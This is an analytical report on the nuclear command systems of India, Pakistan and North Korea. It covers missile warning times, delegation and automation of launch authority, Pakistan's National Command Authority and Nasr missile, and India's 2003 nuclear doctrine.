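# Automation pressures on the nuclear command systems of India, Pakistan and North Korea

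## What a nuclear command system does, and how little warning time these states have

India, Pakistan and North Korea are the newest of the world's nine nuclear-armed states. India set off a single nuclear device in 1974, India and Pakistan each tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and North Korea held its first test in 2006. Each is close to an enemy. India and Pakistan share a border and have a long dispute over Kashmir. Pyongyang, the North Korean capital, is about 195 km from Seoul, the capital of South Korea, a US ally. A missile can cross such distances in less time than it takes to convene a cabinet by telephone, and the governments of Pakistan and North Korea have particular reason to fear that they themselves would be the target.

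A government in that position can hand part of the launch decision to officers in the field, to a plan written beforehand, or to a machine. This allows a launch when the leader can't give the order, but it also makes a launch against the leader's wishes possible.

### From sensor to launch

A nuclear command system is the set of people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state decides on, orders or prevents the use of nuclear weapons. Specialists call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. States guard the details closely and do not all use the term, but Hayes (2021) argues in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* that every nuclear state has to perform much the same functions in one way or another.

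A nuclear command system responds to an attack in a fixed sequence. First, a ground radar or a satellite that senses the heat of rocket exhaust detects a rising object. Duty officers then assess whether it is a missile, where it is going, and whether it fits what intelligence officers know about the other side's forces. If they believe the signal, they contact the leader, who consults advisers and decides how to respond. An order to launch carries a code or other proof of origin, so that the missile crew can confirm it is genuine before unlocking the weapon and firing.

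A nuclear command system must ensure that weapons work when the leader orders their use, which is called positive control, and that they are not used or set off at any other time, which is called negative control. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between the two the always/never dilemma. In a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), he and Giles David Arceneaux argue that measures which help with one usually hurt the other. Extra layers of authorisation protect against a rogue colonel, but they slow the response and leave the arsenal more exposed to an attack on the leadership. Letting the colonel fire alone reduces those problems but raises the risk of unauthorised use.

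Some negative controls are technical, such as the permissive action link, a coded lock in the warhead that delays misuse but does not rule it out. A simpler control is to keep weapons de-mated, with the warhead stored apart from the missile or aircraft. A canisterised missile is sealed in its launch tube, possibly with its warhead already fitted, which makes it readier to launch but removes some of that protection.

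### When the leader is dead or cut off

A decapitation strike is an attack meant to kill a state's leaders or cut them off from their forces. For example, a missile could destroy the capital and leave the commander of a missile brigade two hundred kilometres away unable to reach anyone. A state can prepare for such a strike in four ways, which news reports often conflate.

Delegation is a leader's transfer of the authority to use nuclear weapons to someone lower in the chain of command. For example, a president might tell a brigade commander during a war that he may fire if he judges it necessary. Pre-delegation is the same transfer made in advance, to take effect if a stated condition arises, such as loss of contact. British submarines carry something close to it, a letter of instructions from the prime minister that the captain opens if contact with London is lost. Under devolution, the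 authority passes to a named successor if the leader dies, and the commander must wait for the successor's order.

Automation means that a machine or a fixed procedure performs a step that would otherwise require a person's judgment. It ranges from software that sorts radar tracks to a device that sends the launch order. The usual precedent for such a device is the Soviet Perimeter system, or "dead hand".

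Each remedy has a political price as well as a military one. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), from a website that specialises in North Korea, works out the prices for its leader, Kim Jong Un, and much of the reasoning would hold for any ruler who distrusts his officers. A successor must sit somewhere other than the leader's bunker, must understand the arsenal, and must be known to the chain of command beforehand. Such a person is a potential rival, and might also decline to retaliate in order to survive. Pre-delegation puts the choice in the hands of officers who may have little idea what is happening beyond their own position. (38 North uses "delegation" more narrowly, for freedom over how to carry out a launch that Kim has already ordered.)

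The automatic model described by 38 North is an order prepared in advance for commanders to execute, so people may still launch the weapons. It is the only arrangement that does not require Kim to share his authority. The distrust that rules out delegation therefore makes a sealed plan or a machine more attractive, which is a reason to expect the pressure to automate to be strongest in a state ruled by one man. However, the arrangement is rigid and gives enemies a strong incentive to target him.

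Vipin Narang, a political scientist then at MIT, argues in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019) that all nuclear states eventually delegate, because at some point somebody other than the leader has to hold a weapon that works. He therefore considers it a mistake to sort states by whether they delegate, and asks instead when they do. By "delegation" he means giving someone the physical ability to fire, with or without the legal authority, which is broader than the definition above. For example, a brigade that has mated warheads, no locks and strict orders to wait has the ability without the authority.

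On Narang's scale, the United States in the Cold War and British submarines are at one end, because they handed over that ability in peacetime. China is at the other, prepared to release its weapons only after absorbing a nuclear strike. States that would delegate in mid-war to frighten a patron into helping, as Israel may have meant to do in 1973, fall in between. Narang places Pakistan and North Korea among the early delegators, which keep tight control in peacetime but loosen it suddenly once a crisis begins. His main example is Pakistan's short-range Nasr missile. India began near China's end of the scale, but by 2019 he saw signs that it might delegate earlier, at least with its submarines. Arceneaux and Feaver also class Pakistan as a state that delegates early in a crisis, but they still class India as a late delegator.

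Narang offers the placements as hypotheses. Outsiders infer most of this from a state's strategy, and no one has seen these systems operate in a nuclear war. But the framework does show the limits of a peacetime inspection. An inspector who found warheads locked in separate stores would learn little about who could fire them three days into a war, and the crews who suddenly gained that ability might never have handled live weapons.

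### How long a missile takes

A rough flight time needs only school physics. Treat the missile as a stone thrown over a flat, airless Earth. To reach a distance R with the least speed v, the thrower aims at 45 degrees, and then R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The stone stays in the air for √2 × v/g. Substituting for v gives

T = √(2R/g)

A missile's calculated flight time is 375 seconds (6.25 minutes) over the 690 km between Islamabad and Delhi, and 199 seconds (3.3 minutes) over the 195 km between Pyongyang and Seoul. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia.

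The physicists Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, derived an equivalent formula and tested its accuracy. The formula covers only the coasting part of the flight, so they add a minute for the engine burn and another for re-entry, which brings a 600 km flight to about eight minutes. The Earth's curvature changes the time by only about ten seconds at that range, but over the 2,000 km from Karachi to the southern tip of India, the simple formula gives 645 seconds while the exact figure is 701. The Earth's rotation changes the Delhi figure by about 12 seconds.

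The attacker's choice of path makes a much larger difference. A missile with range to spare can fly a depressed trajectory, low and fast, instead of the high arc that uses the least energy. Mian and colleagues simulated a missile that launched at 11 degrees, peaked at 54 km and covered 611 km in 312 seconds. On its longest-range path, the same missile climbed to 250 km and flew 1,082 km. The attacker gives up range to save about three minutes.

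Other published figures are in the same range. Lewis's *Night of Murder* gives a flight time of about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen missile to reach New Delhi and under six for an Indian Pralay to reach Islamabad. Both times would be shorter on a depressed trajectory.

Published warning times for Korea are less precise. WCCB Charlotte's *Missile Defense 101* puts Seoul's between essentially zero, for artillery, and six minutes. According to CNS's *Preliminary Analysis*, North Korea's KN-23 missile flies a depressed trajectory that shortens its flight and keeps it below the view of some radars. The missile can also manoeuvre, and 38 North's *Assessing the Maneuverability of North Korea’s KN-23/Hwasong-11A SRBM* (2026) explains that this makes its destination harder to predict. The same geometry applies to a missile flying north, although South Korea is unlikely to launch from central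 Seoul. The formula does not cover aircraft or cruise missiles.

### What is left for the decision

Warning time is shorter than flight time because a missile must be detected and tracked before a warning can be given. Mian and colleagues considered a hypothetical Indian radar at Ambala air base, 437 km from the Pakistani base at Sargodha. The curve of the Earth, and the need to keep the beam clear of ground clutter, would hide a missile on a depressed trajectory until it had climbed to about 30 km, 87 seconds after launch. Operators would need some 20 seconds more to work out where it was heading, so the warning would come about 110 seconds after launch. A warning satellite could detect the exhaust once the missile cleared the clouds, but this would gain only half a minute to a minute.

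The best-documented timings for the later steps are American. Mian and colleagues summarise a reconstruction by the analyst Bruce Blair, in which US officers had three minutes to judge whether a warning was real and sending launch orders took about two. The table adds an assumed minute for reaching the leader and applies the same allowances to all three cases. The flight times on the two ordinary paths include two minutes for engine burn and re-entry, which is probably too much for a flight as short as the Korean one.

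| Seconds | Islamabad–Delhi, ordinary path | 611 km, depressed path | Pyongyang–Seoul, ordinary path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 495 | 312 | 319 |
| Detecting and tracking | −110 | −110 | −110 |
| Confirming | −180 | −180 | −180 |
| Reaching the leader | −60 | −60 | −60 |
| Sending the order | −120 | −120 | −120 |
| Left for deciding | 25 | −158 | −151 |

A state that wants to launch on warning, meaning to fire after it detects an attack and before the attack lands, would not have even the 25 seconds, because its own missiles also need time to get away. Blair puts that time at three minutes for an American Minuteman and up to eight for Russian missiles. Mian and colleagues concluded that South Asian leaders would have no time to deliberate, and that any response within the warning time would have to be "predetermined and automatic".

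Automation cannot make a missile rise above the horizon any sooner, so most of the 110 seconds would remain. The largest saving would come from confirmation, because software can compare radar and satellite tracks faster than officers on a conference call. If machines cut confirmation to 30 seconds, and the call to the leader and the outgoing order to 15 seconds each, the chain would take 170 seconds. The leader would then have more time to decide, with more than two minutes in the two harder cases and more than five on the ordinary path to Delhi. But the launch itself takes three minutes, which is more than the two harder cases leave, so a government determined to fire before impact would still need to make its decision in advance.

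People use the minutes that automation would save to catch mistakes. Scientific American notes that geese can cause false alarms on radar, and reflected sunlight can cause them on satellites. Between 1977 and 1984, the American system produced an average of 2,598 warnings of possible missile attack a year, and about one in twenty needed further analysis. In 1980, officers took eight minutes to establish that one warning was false, which is as long as a missile takes to fly from Sargodha to Delhi. Designers can set a radar to ignore weaker signals, but it will then miss some real missiles, and no setting eliminates both kinds of error.

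The case for launching quickly rests on the fear that weapons will be destroyed before they can be used. A state that can hide or protect enough of them can wait, find out what happened and respond hours later. China has long planned on this basis. In Narang and Sagan's volume, Christopher Clary expects weaker nuclear states to rely mainly on concealment and mobility, and doubts that launch on warning is workable between India and Pakistan at all. Hiding weapons is also dangerous, because it puts armed missiles on public roads and crews out of reach. It doesn't solve the problem of decapitation either. If only one person can give the order, and that person may be killed, a state still needs one of the four remedies or a leadership that can itself survive.

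### The three arsenals

Arceneaux and Feaver expect the pressure for speed to be worst for states with a small arsenal, little territory to retreat into, and a nuclear-armed enemy. The arsenals here are small by American and Russian standards. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan about 170. North Korea had probably assembled around 60 and held enough fissile material for at least 90 in total. India's arsenal had grown slightly over the previous year, while Pakistan's had not changed.

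The readiness of a state's warheads is harder to estimate than their number. Nearly all of the world's 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert belong to Russia and the United States. Kristensen and Korda now think India may have begun to put a few warheads aboard a single submarine on occasional patrols, although outsiders had assumed for decades that it kept its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime. National Herald's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads on missiles in peacetime, says SIPRI* (2026) gives SIPRI's count of deployed Indian warheads as 12.

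## 1998 to 2003: India and Pakistan set up their nuclear command authorities

The practice of keeping warheads apart from launchers, which India may now be abandoning, began before either India or Pakistan had a formal body to decide on nuclear use. When the two countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, scientists at India's Department of Atomic Energy apparently still had custody of the country's weapons. In Pakistan, the army chief controlled nuclear decisions. Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, recounts that a departing president handed all nuclear matters to the army chief in July 1993, and that the government elected that autumn did not take them back. Feroz Hassan Khan is a retired brigadier who worked in the Strategic Plans Division, the secretariat that runs Pakistan's arsenal, so he knows its routines but is not a neutral witness.

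After the tests, Pakistan publicised its command structure and kept its doctrine secret, while India did nearly the reverse. Khan says the secrecy was meant to keep India guessing. If Pakistan declared that it would use nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, India would have room for a conventional war. If it threatened to use them early, India might call its bluff.

### Pakistan's National Command Authority

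Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division was operating by early 1999, before General Pervez Musharraf overthrew the elected government in October. On 2 February 2000, Musharraf's National Security Council approved a National Command Authority above it. Under the official text, published in the Acronym Institute's *Pakistan Announces Nuclear-Weapons Command-and-Control Mechanism, February 2000* (2000), the head of government chairs the authority's two committees. The Employment Control Committee, which handles deployment and use, also includes the ministers of foreign affairs, defence and the interior, the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, the three service chiefs and the head of the Strategic Plans Division. The Development Control Committee includes the military leaders and scientists, and oversees the building of the arsenal.

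The Strategic Plans Division has more than a hundred officers under an army lieutenant general. According to Khan, it plans operations, guards the warheads, controls their movement and transmits the Authority's orders. It answered to the chairman of the joint chiefs, a post that Pakistan abolished when it changed its constitution in 2025. Each service also has a strategic forces command, which trains crews and maintains missiles or aircraft but has no operational control over them.

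When the head of government is a civilian, the employment committee has four civilians and five officers. Accounts differ on how it would decide. Rediff's *Musharraf heads Pakistan's nuclear command* (January 2003) cited a Pakistani newspaper report that the Authority had to be unanimous and that no individual could order nuclear use. Rehman, in *Nuclear Command and Control Systems*, an article from a Pakistani think tank, describes a looser rule from the same year, under which a majority would suffice if consensus proved impossible. If the secretary has a vote, the officers could form that majority alone. Either rule is practical only for a decision that Pakistan can take over hours or days. In a surprise attack, nobody could assemble and poll nine people in the eight minutes that a missile takes to arrive.

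In 2000 Musharraf chaired Pakistan's nuclear command authority as head of government. By 2003 Pakistan had a prime minister again, but Musharraf, now president, was still chairman. In December 2007 he issued an ordinance that made the president chairman by law and let the chairman "delegate all or any of these powers and functions" to the head of the Strategic Plans Division or another person of his choice. Read literally, the delegation clause would cover the power to order a launch. Parliament turned the ordinance into an act in 2010 and made the prime minister chairman. Khan writes that the chairman can still delegate under the act.

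The authority of Pakistan's prime minister is largely formal. Khan concludes that the military has effectively directed nuclear command since the coup of 1977, and he finds it hard to believe that a prime minister in conflict with the generals would have full control of it. Nawaz Sharif's party promised in 2013 to reform the Authority but did not do so after winning the election. In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux draws on interviews with retired officers and officials in both countries and likewise finds that military commanders hold the real authority, although it legally belongs to civilians.

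Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division from 2000 to 2013, has said that a twelve-character code unlocks the country's nuclear weapons. Khan told Arceneaux that two or three people must act together at every step, so no one can prepare or fire a weapon alone.

The value of the codes depends on who has them. Khan expects the Strategic Plans Division to release them to the crews only after the Authority has approved a launch. But another retired general, Mahmud Durrani, suggested in 2004 that they were already at military bases, where officers could assemble them on the orders of unit commanders. Arceneaux also thinks technical teams at the bases can probably bypass the locks, and he quotes a 2003 article in which Khan himself wrote that the custodians must be "capable of launch even if orders from the NCA are not received". If Durrani is right, the controls would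 stop a lone officer but not a commander whose staff obeyed him. Pakistan has not published its procedures, so outsiders can't confirm who holds the codes.

### The lessons of Kargil and the 2001-02 standoff

In the spring of 1999, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied heights near the Indian town of Kargil. India drove them out over the following weeks without widening the war. Some Indian leaders concluded that two nuclear states could still fight. In January 2000, India's defence minister and army chief proposed a doctrine of limited war, in which operations would be small and short enough to end before Pakistan considered using nuclear weapons.

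After gunmen attacked India's parliament in December 2001, the Indian and Pakistani armies mobilised and faced each other for ten months. India's forces took so long to assemble that diplomats had time to intervene. Indian planners then worked on a plan for a faster attack, later nicknamed Cold Start, that might come with almost no warning.

Khan describes what Pakistan's planners took from these events. They had assumed that their weapons could stay in storage, with cities as the likely targets, and that a crisis would build slowly enough for them to raise the alert. They now wanted an arsenal that could move quickly from storage to the field, and nuclear plans that fitted the army's conventional ones. In early 2002, at the height of the standoff, Kidwai told two Italian scientists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India

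- conquered a large part of its territory,
- destroyed a large part of its forces,
- strangled its economy, for example by a naval blockade, or
- destabilised it from within.

Khan considers these conditions deliberately imprecise. All four would normally take days or longer to develop. Khan estimated in an interview with Arceneaux that an Indian offensive would need one to two weeks to break through. A general who fears this kind of defeat would gain little from a computer that saves ninety seconds. He is more likely to worry that units near the front will lose contact with headquarters while they still have weapons to fire, and the obvious remedy is to give authority to people.

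India's reforms moved slowly. *Time to rethink NFU* traces the country's new nuclear force headquarters to the defence reforms after Kargil and dates the first paper on it to September 2001. This is weak evidence, because the source is a press column known from a repost on an Indian defence forum. At the end of 2002, Musharraf made remarks that an Indian member of parliament described as a threat to answer conventional war with atomic weapons, in a question recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Review of nuclear defence policy* (2003). The Indian cabinet's security committee met a few days after the remarks, on 4 January 2003.

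### India's statement of January 2003

India published a draft doctrine in August 1999. The draft, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, gives the prime minister "or the designated successor(s)" the authority to release nuclear weapons. Not everyone in Delhi wanted an elaborate system to support this authority. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) quoted the Indian analyst Kapil Kak, who saw no need to copy Western command structures "which we can ill afford".

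The Prime Minister's Office (2003) statement issued after the January meeting is still the main official account of India's nuclear command. It announced a Nuclear Command Authority with two councils. The Political Council, under the prime minister, is the only body that can authorise nuclear use. The Executive Council, under the national security adviser, gives advice and carries out the Political Council's orders. The Arms Control Association noted at the time that it was unclear whether this structure was new or had already existed in secret.

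The government also appointed a commander-in-chief for a new Strategic Forces Command, which would manage the nuclear forces. According to Joseph (2003), in *India sets up Strategic Forces Command*, he was to report to the chairman of the chiefs of staff committee. Rehman writes, however, that the prime minister can also contact the command directly.

The doctrine in the statement centred on no first use and massive retaliation. India would use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on its territory or on its forces anywhere, though it kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. Its response to a first strike would be large enough to cause unacceptable damage. India's National Security Advisory Board had urged a review of no first use, but the defence minister, George Fernandes, rejected the idea. Dawn reported that he argued India could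 strike back adequately after a nuclear attack.

The ministers also approved "alternate chains of command for retaliatory nuclear strikes in all eventualities", but did not name anyone in these chains. The phrase could cover devolution to another politician or pre-delegation to an officer. Devolution is the more natural reading, because the same statement reserves authorisation for the civilian political leadership and the 1999 draft mentions successors. Rehman describes a complete alternate authority whose members are undisclosed, and complains that the arrangement leaves unclear who could give the order.

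Dawn pointed out that the ministers had not commented on how little time India would have to respond to an attack. India's doctrine made this less of a problem than it would be for a state that planned to launch on warning. If India kept its no-first-use promise, it would not fire before the first nuclear explosion.

### Warheads in separate stores

The January statement did not cover how India stored its weapons, but outsiders have pieced this together from interviews and specialist studies, which Arceneaux summarises. At least until the mid-2000s, the Department of Atomic Energy held the fissile cores, a defence research agency held the detonators and other parts, and the armed forces held the missiles and aircraft. A launch required four stages: arming the weapons, dispersing them, mating them to missiles or aircraft, and releasing them to the military. The prime minister's office had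 to authorise each stage.

Keeping the parts of each weapon separate made hasty use much harder. If an Indian radar crew mistook a flock of birds for a missile, and the prime minister believed the warning and wanted to fire at once, staff from three organisations would first have to bring the parts together. Long before they finished, the supposed missile's failure to arrive would have shown that the warning was false. The separation would also prevent a nuclear launch by a rogue officer, who had no warhead, or by an automatic launch device, whose missile would be unarmed.

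De-mated storage suited India's no-first-use policy because India did not need to fire quickly. It needed enough components, people and communications to survive an attack so that it could assemble its weapons afterwards. But a strike on the leadership could leave the survivors with intact components and no order to assemble them. Arceneaux describes this as a system that may "fail safe", meaning that the weapons go unused. An alternate chain of command reduces that risk without giving crews assembled weapons.

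It is uncertain how much protection India would have without separate storage. Arceneaux's Indian interviewees spoke of technical locks, and he thinks arming a weapon probably requires a code. But Rehman cites Verghese Koithara, a retired vice admiral, who concluded in 2012 that India's leaders lacked confidence in electronic controls. If Koithara was right, India relied heavily on separate storage, and its move to canisterised missiles gives up its most dependable safeguard.

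Pakistan also separates its warheads from its missiles in peacetime, and the fissile cores from the detonators, but analysts think the parts are within ten kilometres of one another, or even at a single site. Khan expects Pakistan to assemble its weapons in a crisis, and thinks it highly unlikely that it would send them into the field unassembled when a surprise attack was possible. Separation would therefore no longer guard against hasty use when leaders were most frightened and least sure of their information, and India might interpret the assembly as preparation to strike. For these reasons, Arceneaux argues in a separate essay that early delegation endangers stability.

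### Arceneaux's explanation

India and Pakistan both had short warning times, yet they chose different command systems. Earlier theories listed pressures on nuclear command without specifying which would prevail when they conflicted. Arceneaux (2019) set out to fill this gap in *Beyond the Rubicon*. He first asks whether the state has a neighbour with much stronger conventional forces and a workable invasion route, then whether coups, rebellions or mass protests threaten its rulers. If the answer to both is no, he asks how much autonomy its military has.

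A stronger neighbour pushes a state to hand weapons to its military sooner, so that even a limited invasion risks nuclear war. Domestic threats have the opposite effect, because rulers want to keep the weapons from their rivals. The military's preference, usually for more control over the weapons, decides the matter only when neither danger is pressing. The table gives his predictions for when crews gain the ability to fire, whether or not they have permission.

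| Stronger neighbour | Domestic threat to rulers | Military autonomy | Crews can fire from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not decisive | Peacetime ("delegative") |
| Yes | Yes | Not decisive | Early in a crisis ("conditional") |
| No | Yes | Not decisive | Late in a crisis ("assertive") |
| No | No | High | Peacetime ("delegative") |
| No | No | Low | Late in a crisis ("assertive") |

Pakistan fits the second row. In the two decades after the tests, India spent an average of $44.1 billion a year on defence and Pakistan spent $7.9 billion. Pakistan's army has also seized power four times. India fits the last row. It is stronger than Pakistan, mountains hinder a Chinese invasion, and its politicians have kept the armed forces out of nuclear policy so thoroughly that Arun Prakash, a retired admiral, called it "a policy of segregation". Leadership of the Strategic Forces Command rotates among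 the services so that none can dominate it. Arceneaux reports that the theory is right in nine of ten cases, including North Korea, though he concedes that data on North Korea are poor.

He also tests whether vulnerable arsenals lead to delegation, and finds that vulnerability explains little. Two neighbours can hit India with nuclear weapons within minutes, yet its leaders kept control. Pakistan planned for early delegation, but its officials cited the threat from India's army rather than fear of a disarming nuclear strike. If he is right, short missile flight times alone are unlikely to make a government give up control.

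That conclusion needs some caution because the Pakistani evidence comes largely from officials and retired officers, and Pakistan benefits if India believes that an invasion would quickly lead to nuclear use. The two threats are also hard to separate, since an invading army can cut communications and overrun storage sites. The theory also assumes that rulers guard the arsenal against domestic rivals, but in Pakistan the army that carried out the coups controls the weapons.

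Arceneaux's result for India depends heavily on treating the Himalayas as a barrier to Chinese invasion. South Asian Voices (2026) describes China as conventionally superior to India. If Arceneaux counted China as a stronger neighbour with a practicable invasion route, his theory would put India in the first row and predict peacetime delegation, which India did not adopt. The same article argues that his three categories no longer fit, because a submarine with mated warheads needs some ability to fire after an attack on the leadership, even if the rest of the force stays under tight control. It proposes a mixed category for governments that delegate control of one part of their arsenal and keep central control of the rest.

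## 2001 to 2018: Pakistan's battlefield missile and the question of advance launch authority

The Nasr, a small army missile, puts more strain on central control than any other Pakistani weapon. It flies only 60 to 70 km, and Pakistan built it to stop Indian tanks. Officials insist that only the National Command Authority could order its use. Several analysts, including former brigadier Khan, doubt that this rule would last beyond the first days of a war.

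### India's faster attack and Pakistan's answer

According to *Hatf-IX/NASR* (Nagappa, Vishwanathan and Malhotra, 2013), the Indian army unveiled Cold Start in April 2004 to remedy the slow mobilisation of 2001-02. Under the plan, according to *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability* (Ahmed, 2016), up to eight independent armoured brigades would cross the border and go no more than 50 km into Pakistan. India could then punish Pakistan, for example after a terrorist attack, and stop before the damage met any of the conditions for nuclear use that Kidwai had listed in 2002.

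In the Carnegie Endowment's *A Conversation with Gen. Khalid Kidwai* (2015), Kidwai said he expected Cold Start to involve eight or nine brigade-sized groups attacking simultaneously within 48 to 96 hours. *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts such a force at 32,000 to 36,000 troops, though it still calls Cold Start an "alleged" plan.

Pakistan already had nuclear missiles that could reach Indian cities and large bases. Kidwai thought some Indians had noticed that it had nothing smaller and concluded that Pakistan would not dare use these missiles against a shallow incursion. The Nasr was meant to give Pakistan a smaller weapon for that situation.

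Pakistan first fired the missile on 19 April 2011, from a truck with two launch tubes, and later switched to a launcher with four. The military's press office said it had "shoot and scoot attributes", meaning the crew can fire and drive away before the enemy hits back. Nagappa and colleagues estimated from photographs that the missile was about 36 cm wide, and they doubted that Pakistan had a reliable warhead to fit it. A warhead that small would probably need plutonium, and they found no evidence that Pakistan had tested a plutonium device in 1998.

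A few such warheads would not physically stop an army. Ahmed cites a calculation that a 15-kiloton explosion, roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb, would destroy about 55 tanks spaced 100 metres apart. If the tanks were 300 metres apart, destroying the same number would take eight weapons. He also cites an estimate by the analyst Ashley Tellis that Pakistan would need 37 weapons of that size to put one Indian armoured division out of action.

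These numbers affect who would need the authority to fire. To break up a division, Pakistan's gunners would have to launch dozens of warheads at moving targets, and headquarters could hardly approve each shot. If they fired only one or two as a warning of worse to come, headquarters could choose the moment itself. Pakistani officials describe a policy closer to the second use, which they call "full spectrum deterrence", and deny that it is a plan for fighting a nuclear war.

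### Why the missile is hard to command

If Indian armour were gathering at the border, Pakistan would first have to get its warheads ready. Samar Mubarakmand, a former director of the complex that builds Pakistan's missiles, said in 2013 that technicians assemble a warhead "only at the eleventh hour", from parts stored in three or four places. However, *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2010) cites an account of a 2008 visit in which Kidwai suggested that warheads might already be mated with their delivery vehicles.

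The launchers must then leave their garrisons and move close to the fighting. According to a US Naval Postgraduate School report cited by Ahmed, their choice of targets quickly narrows as an Indian column advances. If the column is 3 km inside Pakistan, the missiles can still hit a wide variety of targets across the border. At 20 km, Pakistan can choose between targets on either side. At 35 km, it would have to fire at its own territory. A launcher 25 km behind the front would then need its full 60 km range just to reach the border.

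Much of this land is in the crowded Punjab, where important roads run near the border. Pakistani planners have denied that they would aim the Nasr at populated areas of their own country. But in 2016 the defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that Pakistan would not hesitate to use its tactical weapons "if anyone steps on our soil".

Once the launchers are in the field, Indian aircraft will hunt for them, and Indian forces may jam or bomb their communications. If the launch decision stays with military headquarters in Rawalpindi, the order may arrive too late or not at all. If a local commander is given launch authority in advance, he may fire when he sees tanks approaching because he expects to lose the missile otherwise. He may also misread a confused battle, or militants or Indian troops may capture the missile.

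Khan sets out three ways Pakistan could handle this. It could keep its weapons in storage, which is safest but makes them less useful as a threat. It could send out separate components and assemble them on orders from the centre, which he thinks unlikely. Or it could send out complete weapons under what he calls partial pre-delegation, where the officers holding them would have backup channels to headquarters and standing instructions to follow if communications failed.

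Khan does not specify what those instructions would be. A commander might be told to fire if tanks passed a certain line, which would be pre-delegation, or to withdraw and wait, which would not.

### How far the tanks get while a commander waits

Nagappa and colleagues estimate that a field commander would wait anywhere from six or seven hours to two days for permission to fire. They give no source for these figures, but the figures can be used for a rough test. The table shows how far inside Pakistan an Indian column would be when the answer arrives. It assumes that the commander asks for permission as the first tanks cross the border and that the column stops at Cold Start's limit of 50 km. The speeds are also assumptions, and the lower one represents stiffer resistance.

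| Average speed | Answer in 30 minutes | Answer in 7 hours | Answer in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km/h | 1 km | 14 km | 48 km |
| 5 km/h | 2.5 km | 35 km | 50 km, reached after 10 hours |

If the column advances at 5 km an hour, then after a seven-hour wait it would be far enough into Pakistan that Pakistan could fire only at its own territory. The missile would need about two minutes to fly 60 km, so nearly all the delay comes from people and communications.

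But the wait would probably be shorter than seven hours if the links worked. Two to four days of Indian preparations would give the National Command Authority time to meet before the first tank crossed, settle most of the question in advance and then send the order in minutes. The tanks might also be much slower. Khan's estimate that India would need one to two weeks to break through implies that, at 50 km a week, the tanks would advance only about 14 km even during a two-day wait. The case for advance authority therefore depends more on whether the commander can reach headquarters at all than on the speed of the tanks.

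### What Pakistani officials have said

Kidwai made the best-known denial before the missile existed, saying in a lecture at the Naval Postgraduate School in October 2006 that "no delegation of authority concerning nuclear weapons is planned". The quotation comes second-hand from a blog post, *Security of Pakistani nuclear weapons*, although Kerr and Nikitin cite a separate write-up of the lecture. Musharraf's ordinance of December 2007 allowed delegation, but this does not contradict Kidwai, since a government can have the power to delegate without planning to use it.

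After the 2011 test, officials extended the denial to the Nasr. As Ahmed summarized their position, Pakistan would not station the missiles forward, "nor will use be delegated to field commanders". Air Commodore Adil Sultan of the Strategic Plans Division contrasted this with NATO, which placed tactical nuclear weapons near the front in Cold War Europe and prepared to let field commanders use them. Kidwai told the Carnegie Endowment audience in March 2015 that the armed services had only administrative and some technical control of the weapons. He complained that critics had diverted the debate to "the lesser issues of command and control". A year later, he dismissed American pressure and said the weapons "are here to stay" (Gul, *Pakistan Rejects US Calls for Curbing Tactical Nuke Weapons*, 2016).

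Officials have also said that the Authority would send the launch code only after deciding to use a Nasr. The code would go to the corps or divisional commander in whose area the missile stood. That officer could still choose the target and judge local conditions, but would have no authority to decide whether to launch.

Sultan's case for central control relies partly on automation. In 2012, after a cruise missile test, the military announced a "fully automated Strategic Command and Control Support System". It described a network that shows leaders at the National Command Center where their forces are and tracks missiles in flight, not one that launches weapons. If it works, it gives those leaders some of the local knowledge that would otherwise be a reason to let the commander in the field decide. Automation then substitutes for delegation, but it fails when the enemy has cut the communication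 links, which is also when delegation is attractive.

### Would the army let go in a war?

Khan has argued for two decades that Pakistan might have to delegate launch authority in advance. In 2003 he wrote that a theatre commander who had lost contact with the national leadership and saw enemy forces entering his area "would probably take matters into his own hands". In 2005 he called partial pre-delegation "an operational necessity", especially for the weaker side. He has also written that if Pakistan had to choose, "battle effectiveness of the nuclear force will trump centralized control".

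His 2003 example describes unauthorised use, which requires a commander who is physically able to fire. If the codes are still in Rawalpindi, he cannot fire the missile. If Durrani was right that the codes were already at the bases, the official ban on delegation would depend on the commander's obedience. Narang, who counts this physical ability as delegation, expects Pakistan to give it to commanders early in a crisis, whatever the formal orders.

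Naeem Salik, another former brigadier from the Strategic Plans Division, warned that battlefield weapons would force a rethink of central control and might lead to pre-delegation, which he considered dangerous. Zafar Nawaz Jaspal, a professor in Islamabad, supported pre-delegation, arguing that field commanders should control the missiles so that the army could combine them credibly with its conventional forces. The fact that he had to argue for delegation suggests that it was not the accepted policy, at least in public.

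Nagappa and colleagues, writing from an Indian research institute, consider pre-delegation highly likely. They point out that the United States and Russia faced the same problem with their tactical weapons, and that the Nasr's short range means it must be deployed near the border, where the centre will find it harder to control. But they argue that India can ignore the Nasr because its warhead is unproven. If they are right about the warhead, a commander with advance authority poses much less danger.

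The army has strong reasons to keep launch authority at headquarters. India threatens massive retaliation even for a nuclear strike on its troops inside Pakistan, so one divisional commander's decision could lead to the destruction of Pakistan's cities, and the generals in Rawalpindi would want to make that decision themselves. They would also have less trouble than NATO did in making it quickly, because NATO's weapons were spread across several allied countries, while Pakistan would deploy its own on its own soil, over short distances and with several backup communication channels. The service chiefs sit on the National Command Authority, so the army would not be waiting for outsiders to decide.

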